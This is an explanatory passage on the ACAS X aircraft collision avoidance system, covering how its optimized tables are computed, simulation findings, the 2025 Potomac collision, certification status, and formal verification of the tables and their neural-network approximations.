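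The penalties in the model determine when an alert is worthwhile. Bai and colleagues set a penalty of 10,000 points for an NMAC and 0.1 points for each time step spent climbing, descending or turning. With these values, one more step of manoeuvring is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than 1 in 100,000. ACAS Xa has many more penalties, which also depend on the type of advisory. Stroeve points out that the published standard for ACAS Xa defines 362 algorithms but leaves out the POMDP and the reward function. A manufacturer can check that its equipment reads the table correctly, but the standard does not show how the designers weighed a collision against a false alarm.

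### Working backwards from the closest approach

The computer fills in the table by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. The score of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, and the maximum is the score of the best action a′ in the next state. The computer already has that score because it calculates the scores for later time steps first.

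A simplified example shows how ACAS X decides when to alert. Relative altitude is divided into bands 200 feet high, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs if the aircraft are in the same band when they pass. At each step, the relative altitude stays in the same band with probability ½ or moves one band up or down with probability ¼ each. Climbing adds one band to this random change. The penalty is 10,000 points for an NMAC and 100 for each step of climbing or descending.

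With one step left and both aircraft in the same band, doing nothing leads to an NMAC half the time, for a score of −5,000. Climbing reduces the chance to a quarter and costs 100, for a score of −2,600. With two steps left, a climb leaves the aircraft in the same band with probability ¼, one band above with probability ½, and two bands above with probability ¼. The best scores from those positions are −2,600, −100 and 0, so climbing scores −650 − 50 − 0 − 100 = −800. Repeating this gives the following scores for two aircraft in the same band:

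| Steps left | Do nothing | Climb |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −256 | −275 |
| 3 | −463 | −369 |
| 2 | −1,350 | −800 |
| 1 | −5,000 | −2,600 |

With four steps left, the system issues no advisory, because the aircraft may well drift apart and there is still time to climb later. With three steps left, it advises the pilot to climb. This threshold follows from the movement probabilities and the penalties rather than from a hand-written rule. Raising the penalty for climbing from 100 to 300 points a step delays the first advisory by one step. Designers can therefore trade nuisance alerts against collision risk by changing the penalties and recomputing the table.

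The tables take up about 80 megabytes for Xa and 5 gigabytes for Xu. In flight, the equipment interpolates between the nearest entries, since an aircraft is rarely exactly on a grid point. It then adds "online costs" for requirements that were hard to include in the model. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes this step, and Stroeve gives the example of suppressing "descend" advisories near the ground. Other rules coordinate the advisories of two equipped aircraft so that they don't both climb.

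After these changes, the advisory that reaches the pilot may not be the best one even in the model. The grid, the interpolation and the online costs each move it away from the calculated optimum by an amount the optimization does not measure. Proving properties of the finished logic is a separate line of research.

### Planning as if the state will soon be known

The table contains scores for known states, but the aircraft has only a belief. ACAS X uses the QMDP shortcut described earlier and averages the scores over the belief:

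Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) × Q(s, a)

The toy table shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are two steps left and the other aircraft is equally likely to be one band above or one band below. If the system knew which, doing nothing for one step would score −700 either way. Climbing would score −125 if the other aircraft is below and −1,450 if it is above, an average of −788, so QMDP waits.

The score of −700 is based on the assumption that the system will know the other aircraft's position at the next step and can then move away from it. If an altimeter error hides that position throughout, the system has to guess a direction with only one step left, and the probability of an NMAC is 22%. Climbing at both steps would have reduced this to 12.5%, even without knowing whether the other aircraft was above or below, because an aircraft that starts early in the wrong direction still has time to pass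 through the other's altitude and continue beyond it.

This weakness usually matters little to ACAS Xa, because new transponder replies arrive every second whatever the pilot does, and random errors average out. An altimeter bias does not average out, and Temizer and colleagues included one in their model of the TCAS sensor, drawing it at random and then keeping it fixed for the whole encounter.

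The QMDP shortcut is harder to justify for sensors with a narrow view. The radar that Temizer and colleagues modelled covers only 15 degrees above and below the aircraft's nose, so a steep manoeuvre can take the intruder out of view. A full POMDP solution accounts for this, but QMDP does not. With narrow-view sensors, their POMDP policies kept the collision risk low by manoeuvring somewhat more.

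The modelled TCAS sensor also has a bearing error with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. At two nautical miles, that is about 2,100 feet sideways, several times the 500 feet that defines an NMAC, so transponder replies alone are a poor basis for telling a pilot which way to turn. Each reading in the model has a 1% chance of missing the intruder, but if the intruder's transponder is off, every reading misses it. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) presentation, describes a 2006 collision over Brazil between an Embraer jet and a Boeing 737. The Embraer crew had not noticed that their transponder and TCAS were not operating, and neither aircraft received an advisory.

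### What the simulations found

The usual measure of a collision avoidance system is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with the system divided by the probability without it. If 100 out of 1,000 simulated encounters end in an NMAC without the system and 10 do with it, the risk ratio is 0.1. Those 10 may include new NMACs that the system caused by sending an aircraft the wrong way. The ratio depends on which encounters are simulated, since a set with many sudden climbs is harder than one in which every aircraft flies straight.

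The Air Current reports that ACAS X on aeroplanes reduced nuisance alerts by 65% and the risk of a mid-air collision by 20% compared with TCAS. If TCAS had a risk ratio of 0.10 on a set of encounters, for example, a 20% reduction would lower it to 0.08. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) also reports that prototypes of ACAS X had a lower NMAC risk than TCAS across several sets of simulated encounters, though this describes only the overall risk.

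The fall in nuisance alerts may also reduce collision risk by making pilots more likely to comply with advisories. According to the FAA, only 65% of pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70% with advisories to descend, and compliance drops close to the ground. Suppose one aircraft has a system that resolves 95% of conflicts when the pilot obeys and none when the pilot does not. At 65% compliance, the risk ratio is 0.38. Improving the logic to resolve 99% of conflicts when the pilot obeys would lower the ratio only to 0.36, but raising compliance to 80% instead would lower it to 0.24. Nobody has established exactly why pilots ignore advisories, but The Air Current cites studies in which fewer nuisance alerts made pilots more likely to respond.

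Bai and colleagues tested how much the model's simplifications reduced safety. Earlier POMDP models had confined the aircraft to a vertical plane and divided that plane into coarse cells. Their model allowed turns and needed no grid for the state, and in simulation it cut the collision risk by a factor of up to 70. Much of the risk that seemed unavoidable in the earlier work may have come from leaving out turns.

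Stroeve made the most detailed comparison of TCAS II and ACAS Xa under realistic errors. It uses four sets of 50,000 random encounters at about 12,000 feet, each between two aircraft with the same system. Every encounter would end in an NMAC if nobody reacted, so the risk ratio for each set is the share of its encounters that still end in one. The sets are not weighted by how often such encounters occur, so the results do not give the risk in ordinary traffic.

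Stroeve mainly wanted to check a shortcut used in earlier validation studies, which simulated each encounter once with perfect altimeters and then added a random altitude error to the final miss distance. The shortcut ignores the possibility that altitude errors change the advisories. In one of Stroeve's examples, two aircraft with ACAS Xa are descending and only one pilot responds to the advisories. With perfect sensors, that pilot is told to keep descending, then to climb five seconds later, and misses the other aircraft by 1,376 feet. With small sensor errors, the second advisory can instead be to descend faster, and the encounter ends in an NMAC. The combined altimeter error has a standard deviation of 76 feet, so under the shortcut an NMAC in this encounter would require an error of almost 17 standard deviations.

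The table shows how much the estimated NMAC probability rises when the simulation feeds altimeter errors into the system instead of adding them at the end.

| Encounters | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical rate | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

Stroeve suggests that ACAS Xa may be less robust to the errors the shortcut hides because its designers tuned its cost function with simulations that used the shortcut. Without sensor errors, however, ACAS Xa had a considerably lower risk than TCAS II in encounters with turns or changes in vertical rate, and a small risk may still be small after a 63% increase. The percentages therefore do not show that ACAS Xa is more dangerous than TCAS II.

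Differences between pilots had a larger effect than sensor errors, and a much larger one than the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa. A slow response can be worse than none. In one encounter, the aircraft missed each other by 659 feet when both pilots reacted normally and by 450 feet when one did not react. When that pilot reacted slowly, the system had reversed the other aircraft's advisory before the pilot responded, and the two manoeuvres brought the aircraft together.

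Stroeve also found that ACAS Xu's early guidance, which keeps aircraft well apart, can prevent one aircraft from ever getting past another. When two uncrewed aircraft met at a 45-degree angle at the same speed and only one followed the guidance, that aircraft kept turning away, turning back towards its route when the guidance allowed it, and having to turn away again. When both followed the guidance, they could push each other further and further from their destinations. This counts as a success under the risk ratio because the aircraft never collide. Like the example of the car that never moves, it shows why a system needs a requirement to reach its goal as well as a safety requirement.

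### The Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the accident partly to failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army.

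The people involved also had incomplete information. The controller told the helicopter crew that the jet was circling to runway 33, but the crew did not receive the word "circling" because of poor radio reception, according to NTSB testimony (2026). The instructor pilot said he had the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed. The jet was one of five aeroplanes approaching from the south in the dark, so the aircraft he saw may not have been the jet.

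The jet had TCAS II, which issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. It did not issue a resolution advisory, because TCAS II suppresses resolution advisories below 1,100 feet above the ground when the aircraft is climbing and below 900 feet when it is descending. The collision happened at about 300 feet. Wagner concludes that TCAS "worked as designed". The helicopter, like most helicopters, had no collision avoidance system.

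These limits, called inhibits, date from a time when transponders could not distinguish an aircraft in the air from one on the ground. Without them, a landing crew could have received an order to climb away from a parked aeroplane. They also prevent false alarms during approaches to parallel runways. Transponders have since improved, but the limits have stayed the same. ACAS Xa has them too, so that crews can switch between the two systems without learning new behaviour.

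Investigators simulated the accident with different equipment. The results come from Wagner, FlightGlobal's report of the FAA's evidence to the inquiry, and a separate NTSB simulation of an ADS-B In display.

| Simulated equipment | Result |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, current inhibits | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier than with TCAS II; no resolution advisory |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet | NMAC risk more than 90% lower |
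| Prototype ACAS Xr on the helicopter, jet's TCAS II unchanged | Traffic advisory 73 seconds before the collision; NMAC risk more than 50% lower |
| ADS-B In with alerts on the jet | First alert 59 seconds before the collision |

The NTSB's figure of "more than 50%" therefore applies to ACAS Xr on the helicopter, not ACAS Xa on the jet. The larger figure for Xa is not evidence that it is the better system, because that simulation also removed most of the altitude limit. These results all apply to the circumstances of one accident and are weak evidence about the risk in ordinary traffic.

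With its current inhibits, ACAS Xa would have given the jet's crew about 28 seconds' warning instead of 20, but no resolution advisory. A fixed rule blocks these advisories below a set altitude, whatever the optimized table recommends. Any assurance about their quality therefore does not cover encounters below that altitude, where aircraft converge on an airport and the risk of a mid-air collision is highest.

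Lowering the limit also has risks. An aircraft about to land may not be able to climb quickly enough to follow an advisory, and a false advisory close to the ground could itself cause an accident. The benefit depends on pilots following advisories in the phase of flight where they now comply least. In the NASA study *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, Rorie and Sadler (2026) showed pilots storyboards of such scenarios. The pilots unanimously favoured lower limits, provided that nuisance alerts near the ground did not increase significantly. The study collected only opinions, so it cannot show how pilots would react in a cockpit.

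In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) sent the FAA 33 recommendations, five of which concern ACAS X directly:

- A-26-32: require the appropriate variant of ACAS X on newly built aircraft that must carry TCAS.
- A-26-33: require operators to retrofit it to existing aircraft that must carry TCAS.
- A-26-34: evaluate whether ACAS Xa can safely give traffic and resolution advisories at lower altitudes.
- A-26-35: if it can, require a retrofit of the version with lower limits.
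- A-26-36: require ACAS Xr on all rotorcraft in Class B airspace, the airspace around the busiest airports, once its standard is published.

The first two recommendations would have done little to help the jet over the Potomac without the lower limits in the next two. The last would have put a collision avoidance system on the helicopter, but that recommendation depends on a standard that did not yet exist.

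### Approved, but not installed

Sources disagree about whether ACAS X is already in use. In *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, a commentary for Leeham News, Bianco claims that the system has been "operational on commercial aircraft for years" and is replacing TCAS II as airlines update their equipment. But The Air Current reported in spring 2026 that the FAA had not certified any commercial version.

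The Air Current's account fits the other evidence better. Much of the confusion comes from the word "approved". RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, accepted the ACAS X standard in September 2018. The FAA issued a technical standard order for Xa and Xo in February 2020, and ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* allowed both from November 2022. These decisions let manufacturers seek approval for a product that meets the standard, but they do not certify a product or put one on an aircraft. Maggard's presentation of September 2023 states that the FAA had not granted any certification under its order or received an application. AIN reported in June 2026 that Europe had approved Xa for operation but that nobody had deployed it. Bianco cites the same approvals but names no certified product, airline or aircraft type.

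Airlines have little reason to switch to ACAS Xa, since US operating rules accept TCAS II. The FAA stopped taking applications for new TCAS II designs in March 2022, but manufacturers can keep supplying the approved ones. Cam Morast, a product manager at the avionics maker ACSS, told AIN that only completely new aircraft types will need ACAS Xa, so he expects it in service between 2035 and 2040.

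Uncrewed aircraft have no such older system to fall back on, and work on their variant is further along. The FAA issued standard orders for ACAS Xu equipment in March 2026. Unmanned Airspace also reports new FAA standards for the supporting airborne radar, which is meant to detect aircraft without a working transponder, which TCAS cannot detect. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* reports that Reliable Robotics has flown scripted encounters for the FAA near a California airport, using a system that is based on ACAS X and guides a remote pilot. ACSS plans to certify ACAS Xu in 2027 and ACAS Xr around 2029.

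Congress could speed up the timetable for airliners, but it has concentrated on ADS-B In. In May 2026 the head of the FAA told the NTSB that the FAA would not impose its own requirement without a law, according to people familiar with the meeting quoted in Hindustan Times' *This $50,000 Safety Fix Is Dividing the Aviation Industry and Washington*. House and Senate negotiators reached a deal on an ADS-B In mandate in November (CBS News, *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*, 2026), though the provisions on military aircraft were still under negotiation (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026). An ADS-B In receiver would show pilots where other aircraft are and could later supply positions to ACAS X, but it does not issue instructions to climb or descend. If the manufacturers' dates hold, uncrewed aircraft will use ACAS X in regular service years before most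 airliners do.

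## What has been proved about ACAS X and its neural-network versions

Because the optimization behind ACAS X does not bound the risk of a collision, several groups have tried to prove safety limits. They have shown that some advisories always prevent an NMAC if the pilot complies, and have found billions of table entries where a provably safe advisory existed but the table recommended another. Nearly all of these proofs assume that the equipment has exact positions and speeds for both aircraft.

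### A safe region for one climb advisory

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues calculated a safe region for each advisory, which is the set of positions and speeds from which a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is impossible as long as the pilot follows that advisory. Checking whether a table entry lies inside a region takes only arithmetic, whereas tracing every possible flight from every entry would take far too long.

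Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same altitude, and ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model requires the pilot to accelerate upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity (g/4, about 8 feet per second squared) or more, until the aircraft is climbing at 25 feet per second or faster. A pilot who reacts at once and does only the minimum reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds. From then on, the height gained after t seconds, in feet, is

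H(t) = 25t − 39

The aircraft is 39 feet lower than if it had climbed at the full rate from the start. Every other response that complies with the advisory takes the aircraft at least this high, so an intruder that stays safely below the minimum path also stays safely below all the others.

Let the intruder start r feet away horizontally and h feet higher, with the horizontal distance closing at v feet per second. The intruder is in the safe region if, at every later time t,

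|r − vt| > 500  or  h < H(t) − 100

Whenever the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, the intruder must be more than 100 feet below. If the intruder starts at the same altitude, the climbing aircraft must gain 100 feet before the horizontal distance shrinks to 500 feet, which takes 5.6 seconds at the minimum climb. If the horizontal distance closes at 800 feet per second (474 knots), the advisory must come while the aircraft are at least 0.8 nautical miles apart.

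A slow pilot makes the safe region much smaller. Jeannin and colleagues allow the aircraft any vertical acceleration up to a limit before the pilot responds, and assume the worst case, in which it accelerates downwards. With a limit of g/3 and a delay of 5 seconds, the aircraft is descending at 3,200 feet per minute when the pilot responds. By then it has lost 134 feet, and it loses another 179 before it stops descending. The table applies their formulas to the same encounter.

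| Response to the advisory | Time until 100 feet above the starting altitude | Distance needed at 800 feet per second |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.6 s | 0.8 nautical miles |
| After 5 s of level flight | 10.6 s | 1.5 nautical miles |
| After 3 s of accelerating downwards | 17.1 s | 2.3 nautical miles |
| After 5 s of accelerating downwards | 29.7 s | 4.0 nautical miles |

A pilot who flies level for 5 seconds needs 10.6 seconds of warning, but a guarantee that covers every possible pilot requires almost three times as much. A system that alerted early enough to meet the requirement in the last row would give many more nuisance alerts.

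### What the theorem assumes

Jeannin and colleagues modelled the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden events such as a new advisory. They used KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about such systems, to prove that no NMAC can occur if ACAS X issues each advisory only inside that advisory's safe region. The theorem covers any number of advisories, any length of time and every acceleration that complies with the current advisory.

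A second theorem also covers the pilot's delay and periods without an advisory. "Clear of conflict" counts as safe only if a safe advisory will still exist one second later, when the system next updates. Both theorems use symbols for the delay, the accelerations and the size of the NMAC zone, so they still hold if those values change. If the table changes, it has to be compared with the safe regions again, but the theorems don't have to be proved again.

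The proof also covers aircraft that are not flying exactly head-on. If two aircraft on straight paths will pass 300 feet apart horizontally, the head-on calculation still works, with the 500-foot radius replaced by √(500² − 300²), or 400 feet. If they will pass more than 500 feet apart horizontally, an NMAC is impossible.

The theorems depend on these assumptions:

- ACAS X knows the exact positions and velocities of both aircraft.
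- Neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed.
- The intruder climbs or descends at a constant rate.
- The pilot complies within the assumed delay and with at least the assumed acceleration.

Jeannin and colleagues defend the assumption of straight paths because most aircraft fly straight most of the time. The assumption about pilots is harder to defend, since the FAA estimates that only 65% of them comply with advisories to climb. The assumption of exact knowledge leaves out sensors, although ACAS X has only a probability distribution over possible states.

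### Checking 649 billion table entries

Jeannin and colleagues first checked a July 2014 version of the table, called Run 12. They examined 4,461,600 head-on encounters in which ACAS X had not yet issued an advisory and the pilot would respond at once. In 44,306 of them, about 1%, the table's choice was not provably safe. The intruder was already too close for any advisory to help in 11,524 of these cases. In the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been provably safe.

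Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) then checked nearly the whole table of the next version, Run 13, in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They compared 648,591,384,375 table points with the safe regions, allowing a pilot delay of 3 seconds. About 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples, where the table's advisory was not provably safe but another was.

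The remaining 97.7% of the table includes both points that are provably safe and points where no advisory could be proved safe, and the published results do not separate the two groups. The 2.3% does not measure the chance of meeting a counterexample in flight, because some points represent common situations and others almost never occur, and the grid is finer where the aircraft are close together.

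In one counterexample, the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet away horizontally and 1,200 feet higher, and is descending at the same rate. The horizontal distance shrinks by 180 feet per second and reaches zero after about 22 seconds. If neither pilot reacts, the aircraft cross in altitude well before then and pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table advises "do not climb". The aircraft gains another 155 feet as it levels off, the intruder descends 1,111 feet, and they pass 67 feet apart, so the advisory turns a safe encounter into an NMAC. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving those estimates as a result.

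Other counterexamples arise when the table gives no advisory. In one, the intruder is 1,000 feet above, 150 feet away horizontally, and descending at 3,000 feet per minute. If the pilot climbs for one second before ACAS X issues an advisory, even an advisory to descend comes too late to prevent an NMAC, though the same advisory a second earlier would have prevented it.

Many of the 15.2 billion counterexamples may be false alarms. The proof assumes that the pilot follows an advisory forever, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it a second later. An advisory can therefore count as a counterexample even if it is safe for the next ten seconds and leaves time for a correction. The list still helped the developers find situations to test in simulation.

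The comparison also leaves out the online costs, which can change the advisory the pilot receives, and it covers only the points of the grid. Between points, ACAS X interpolates the scores, which can produce an advisory that doesn't score highest at either neighbouring point. For example, suppose three advisories score 10, 0 and 6 at one point and 0, 10 and 6 at the next. Halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 6, so the third advisory scores highest there, though it is second at both points.

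### An intruder that can manoeuvre

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* drops the assumption that the intruder keeps a constant vertical rate. It treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder may accelerate up or down, up to a limit c, and may change its acceleration at any time. Real intruders don't try to collide, but a proof that holds against one that does also covers a pilot who makes the wrong move by accident.

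ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the pilot has to respond without knowing how the intruder will accelerate. The winning strategy is to accelerate at g/4 + c instead of g/4, where c is the intruder's maximum acceleration. The aircraft's acceleration away from the intruder is then at least g/4 whatever the intruder does, so the original safe region remains valid. If the intruder can accelerate at up to g/8, the pilot needs 3g/8. The guarantee fails if the pilot's aircraft cannot accelerate at g/4 + c.

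A separate proof lets the intruder vary the closing speed between zero and a maximum, by turning or changing speed, as long as it doesn't turn round and give chase. None of the proofs lets the intruder move freely both vertically and horizontally. Another version accepts an advisory that is safe for a limited time, rather than forever, if a safe follow-up will exist at the end of that time. This makes the model more realistic but the proof much longer, at about 3,400 steps instead of 163 for the simplest case.

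However, these theorems guarantee less about the pilot's response. The 2015 work proved that every response that complies with a safe advisory prevents an NMAC, whereas the game proof shows only that at least one response does. A pilot who follows a climb advisory at the standard acceleration of g/4 could still collide with an intruder that climbs at the same time, and the advisory does not specify how much more acceleration is needed.

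The work also does not compare the new safe regions with the ACAS X table, so it remains unknown how often the real system's advisories fall inside those regions. Like the earlier proofs, it assumes exact measurements of the aircraft's position and velocity.

### The probability of an NMAC

In a worst-case proof, a pilot who responds a second late counts the same as one who never responds, because both break the proof's assumptions. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) calculated probabilities instead in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They rebuilt an early published version of ACAS X and wrote their own model checker for it.

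In their model, a pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory has a 1/6 chance of starting to comply each second, so about 16% of pilots still haven't responded after 10 seconds. The encounters begin 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, with altitudes and vertical rates that make a collision likely.

The probability of an NMAC from the worst starting position was about 7 in 10,000. When von Essen and Giannakopoulou considered only pilots who always respond at once, the highest probability fell to about 2 in 100 million, roughly 30,000 times lower, so almost all the risk in this model comes from slow responses. The most likely NMAC with a prompt pilot required the intruder to start climbing faster and then slow its climb at the wrong moment.

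The model checker also found states in which the table gave no advisory although the probability of an NMAC was over 10%. For example, two aircraft in level flight could be within 100 feet vertically and less than 12 seconds from meeting. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou attribute the missing advisories to the penalties in the optimization. Presumably, an advisory is penalized even when it is likely to come too late, so the system gets a better score by not issuing one. The probability of reaching such a state was at most 0.3% from any starting position.

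They also recomputed the table on a finer grid with the same penalties. They expected this to make it safer, but the probability of an NMAC rose and the number of alerts fell. Better information from the finer grid let the optimizer raise the total score, which was easiest to do by alerting less often. A better solution to the optimization problem can therefore be more dangerous. After they adjusted the penalties for the finer grid, the probability of an NMAC was about 20% lower than with the original table.

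The grid also affected the risk estimates. For the original table, the average probability of an NMAC was 4.9 in 10,000 on a coarse grid and 2.9 in 10,000 on a fine one. Nearly 39 million simulated encounters without a grid gave about 2.5 in 10,000. The coarser calculations overestimated the risk here, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou note that nothing guarantees this.

The model includes random pilot behavior and random aircraft movements, but no sensor errors. At every step, the table receives the true altitude difference and vertical rates.

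### What happens when the tracker is noisy

In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues tested what happens to a guarantee when its assumptions about sensors fail. They built a safety filter for ACAS X from proofs similar to those of Jeannin and colleagues. A safety filter blocks or corrects actions that would break a safety condition.

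Every second, the filter checks whether a safe plan would still be available if it waited another second. If so, it does not restrict ACAS X's choice. If not, the filter changes the scores to favour a provably safe plan. When no plan is provably safe, it favours the plan with the largest worst-case vertical separation.

Kouskoulas and colleagues tested the filter in 12,109 deliberately difficult simulated encounters. In each, a version of the table called Run 14 gave advice that could lead a compliant pilot into an NMAC, although safe advice existed. About 90% of the encounters led to an NMAC with ACAS X alone, and none did with the filter added and sensor noise within the range the proofs assumed.

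The next test used the noise from ACAS X's tracking software, while the filter was still designed for perfect measurements. The NMAC rate with the filter rose to about 45%. This was half the rate without the filter, but the guarantee no longer held. The noise was not unusual, since the developers had used the same noise to tune ACAS X.

In one of these encounters, the true horizontal distance between the aircraft fell smoothly from 600 to 500 feet, while the tracker's estimate jumped from 50 to 800 feet. The tracker measures the straight-line distance to the other aircraft and calculates the horizontal distance from it, which is difficult when one aircraft is nearly above the other. Suppose the straight-line distance is 1,000 feet and the altitude difference is 950 feet. By Pythagoras, the horizontal distance is 312 feet. But an error of up to 50 feet in the straight-line measurement could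 put the calculated distance anywhere from 0 to 447 feet. The developers made the tracker more stable in later versions.

A proof can allow for sensor error by requiring the plan to work for every state that could have produced the reading. In Stroeve's simulations, the combined altimeter error had a standard deviation of 76 feet. To allow for an error three times that size, the climbing aircraft in the earlier example would have to gain another 228 feet, which takes 9 more seconds. Even then, if the errors follow a normal distribution, about 1 encounter in 740 would have an error larger than this in the dangerous direction.

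In 500,000 encounters that represented ordinary traffic, the filter lowered the probability of an NMAC from 1.69 to 1.63 in 10,000, a change small enough to be due to chance. The dangerous situations that the proofs had uncovered were too rare to show up in this test, so nobody knows how much the filter would reduce risk in practice.

### From a table to 45 neural networks

The table for ACAS Xu, the version for large uncrewed aircraft, was too big for existing avionics. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) replaced it with neural networks that take the state of the encounter as input and approximate the table's score for each advisory. They trained the networks to match the table's scores and, above all, to prefer the same advisory. In simulation, the networks performed as well as the table.

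*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes the networks that most researchers use. There are 45, each for a different combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons, and five outputs, one score for each possible advisory. Each network has 13,305 adjustable numbers, so all 45 have about 600,000. At four bytes each, these numbers take up 2.4 megabytes, compared with 5 gigabytes for the full tables.

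The networks only approximate the table, so a proof about the table does not apply to them. If the table scores a left turn at −100 and a right turn at −101, an error of just over one point in a network's scores is enough to reverse the advice.

### How Reluplex checks a network

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method for proving properties of a network for every input in a given range. The neurons in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. Both cases are linear, and computers are good at solving systems of linear equations and inequalities.

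A network with two neurons shows how this helps. The input x is between 0 and 3, and the output is y:

p = max(0, x − 1)

q = max(0, 2 − x)

y = p + q

To prove that y is never less than 1, the solver looks for a counterexample, an x that makes y less than 1. Each neuron is either active, passing on its input, or inactive, so there are four cases:

| Neuron p | Neuron q | Possible inputs | Output y |
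|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | x from 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Active | Inactive | x from 2 to 3 | x − 1, so at least 1 |
| Inactive | Active | x from 0 to 1 | 2 − x, so at least 1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | None | None |

No case allows y to be less than 1, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs at once.

With 300 neurons, there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver lets a neuron's output be inconsistent with its input at first and corrects it later. It splits a neuron into its two cases only if it has to.

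In the example, the solver has to split only p, not q. If p is active, y equals x − 1 + q. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so q is at least 2 − x, and y is at least 1. If p is inactive, x is at most 1, so q and y are both at least 1.

The test case was the family of 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks, each with eight layers (counting input and output) and 300 ReLUs, according to *Reluplex*. The solver proved several properties of them, including one about the "clear of conflict" advisory. Earlier methods could handle only networks about a tenth as large. The prototype networks have since become a standard test for verification tools.

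### From one output to a whole encounter

A property of a network's output applies to one decision at a time. Suppose Reluplex proves that the network always advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and within two nautical miles. The network could still advise left, then right, then left again. Every advisory would satisfy the property, but the aircraft would keep flying roughly straight towards the intruder.

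Such a property also does not cover sensor error, because it concerns the reading that the network receives. If the reading puts the intruder on the wrong side, the network can give the advisory that the property requires and still turn the aircraft towards the intruder.

Reluplex cannot check whether every advisory lies inside the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* points out that solvers of this kind cannot represent continuous motion and can only handle regions with straight edges. The safe regions have parabolic edges because an accelerating aircraft follows a parabola.

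Closed-loop reachability analysis deals with the whole encounter by following the network and the aircraft together:

1. Divide the possible positions, headings and speeds into small cells.
2. For each cell, use a network verifier to find every advisory that the network might give anywhere in it.
3. Move the cell forward in time under each of those advisories, and mark every cell that the aircraft could reach.
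4. Repeat until the aircraft have passed each other. If no marked cell includes an NMAC, the encounter is safe.

The method is cautious because it rounds outwards to whole cells. If an aircraft is 300 to 400 feet above the intruder and can rise by up to 25 feet, it ends up between 300 and 425 feet above. With cells 100 feet high, the method marks everything from 300 to 500 feet as reachable. These errors accumulate, so the analysis may report a possible collision that could never happen. Smaller cells reduce the errors but take longer to compute.

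This approach can account for sensor error. In step 2, the verifier checks a larger cell that contains every reading the sensor might give. As long as the error stays within the assumed limit, the proof holds even if the same error persists throughout the encounter, as with the fog in the obstacle-detector example. A limit on sensor error does not cover an intruder that the sensors miss entirely.

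Julian and Kochenderfer used reachability analysis to prove that neural networks modelled on ACAS X prevent near mid-air collisions when the aircraft's movements stay within narrow limits. When they widened the limits, they found encounters that might be unsafe.

In 2021, Katz, Julian and colleagues used the same idea to bound the probability of a collision. If the verifier cannot determine which of two advisories the network will give in a cell, the calculation uses the more dangerous one. In the earlier altitude-band example, with one step left, doing nothing leads to an NMAC with probability ½ and climbing with probability ¼, so if the network might do either, the bound is ½. The calculation accounts for random aircraft movements but assumes that the network receives the true state.

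In 2022, Bak and Tran showed that the prototype networks can allow collisions. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, which left a finite number of cases to analyse, and worked backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. Whenever this failed to prove safety, they made the grid finer, until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also led to a collision. These collisions occurred even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advisories instantly and an intruder that flies straight.

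This is consistent with the simulations in which the networks did as well as the table, since a sample of encounters can easily miss rare failures. It does not show that the ACAS Xu equipment covered by the FAA's 2026 standard orders is unsafe, because Bak and Tran analysed early prototypes. But researchers had spent five years proving individual properties of those prototype networks before anyone showed that the networks could fail at their main task.

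## An aircraft that taxis by camera

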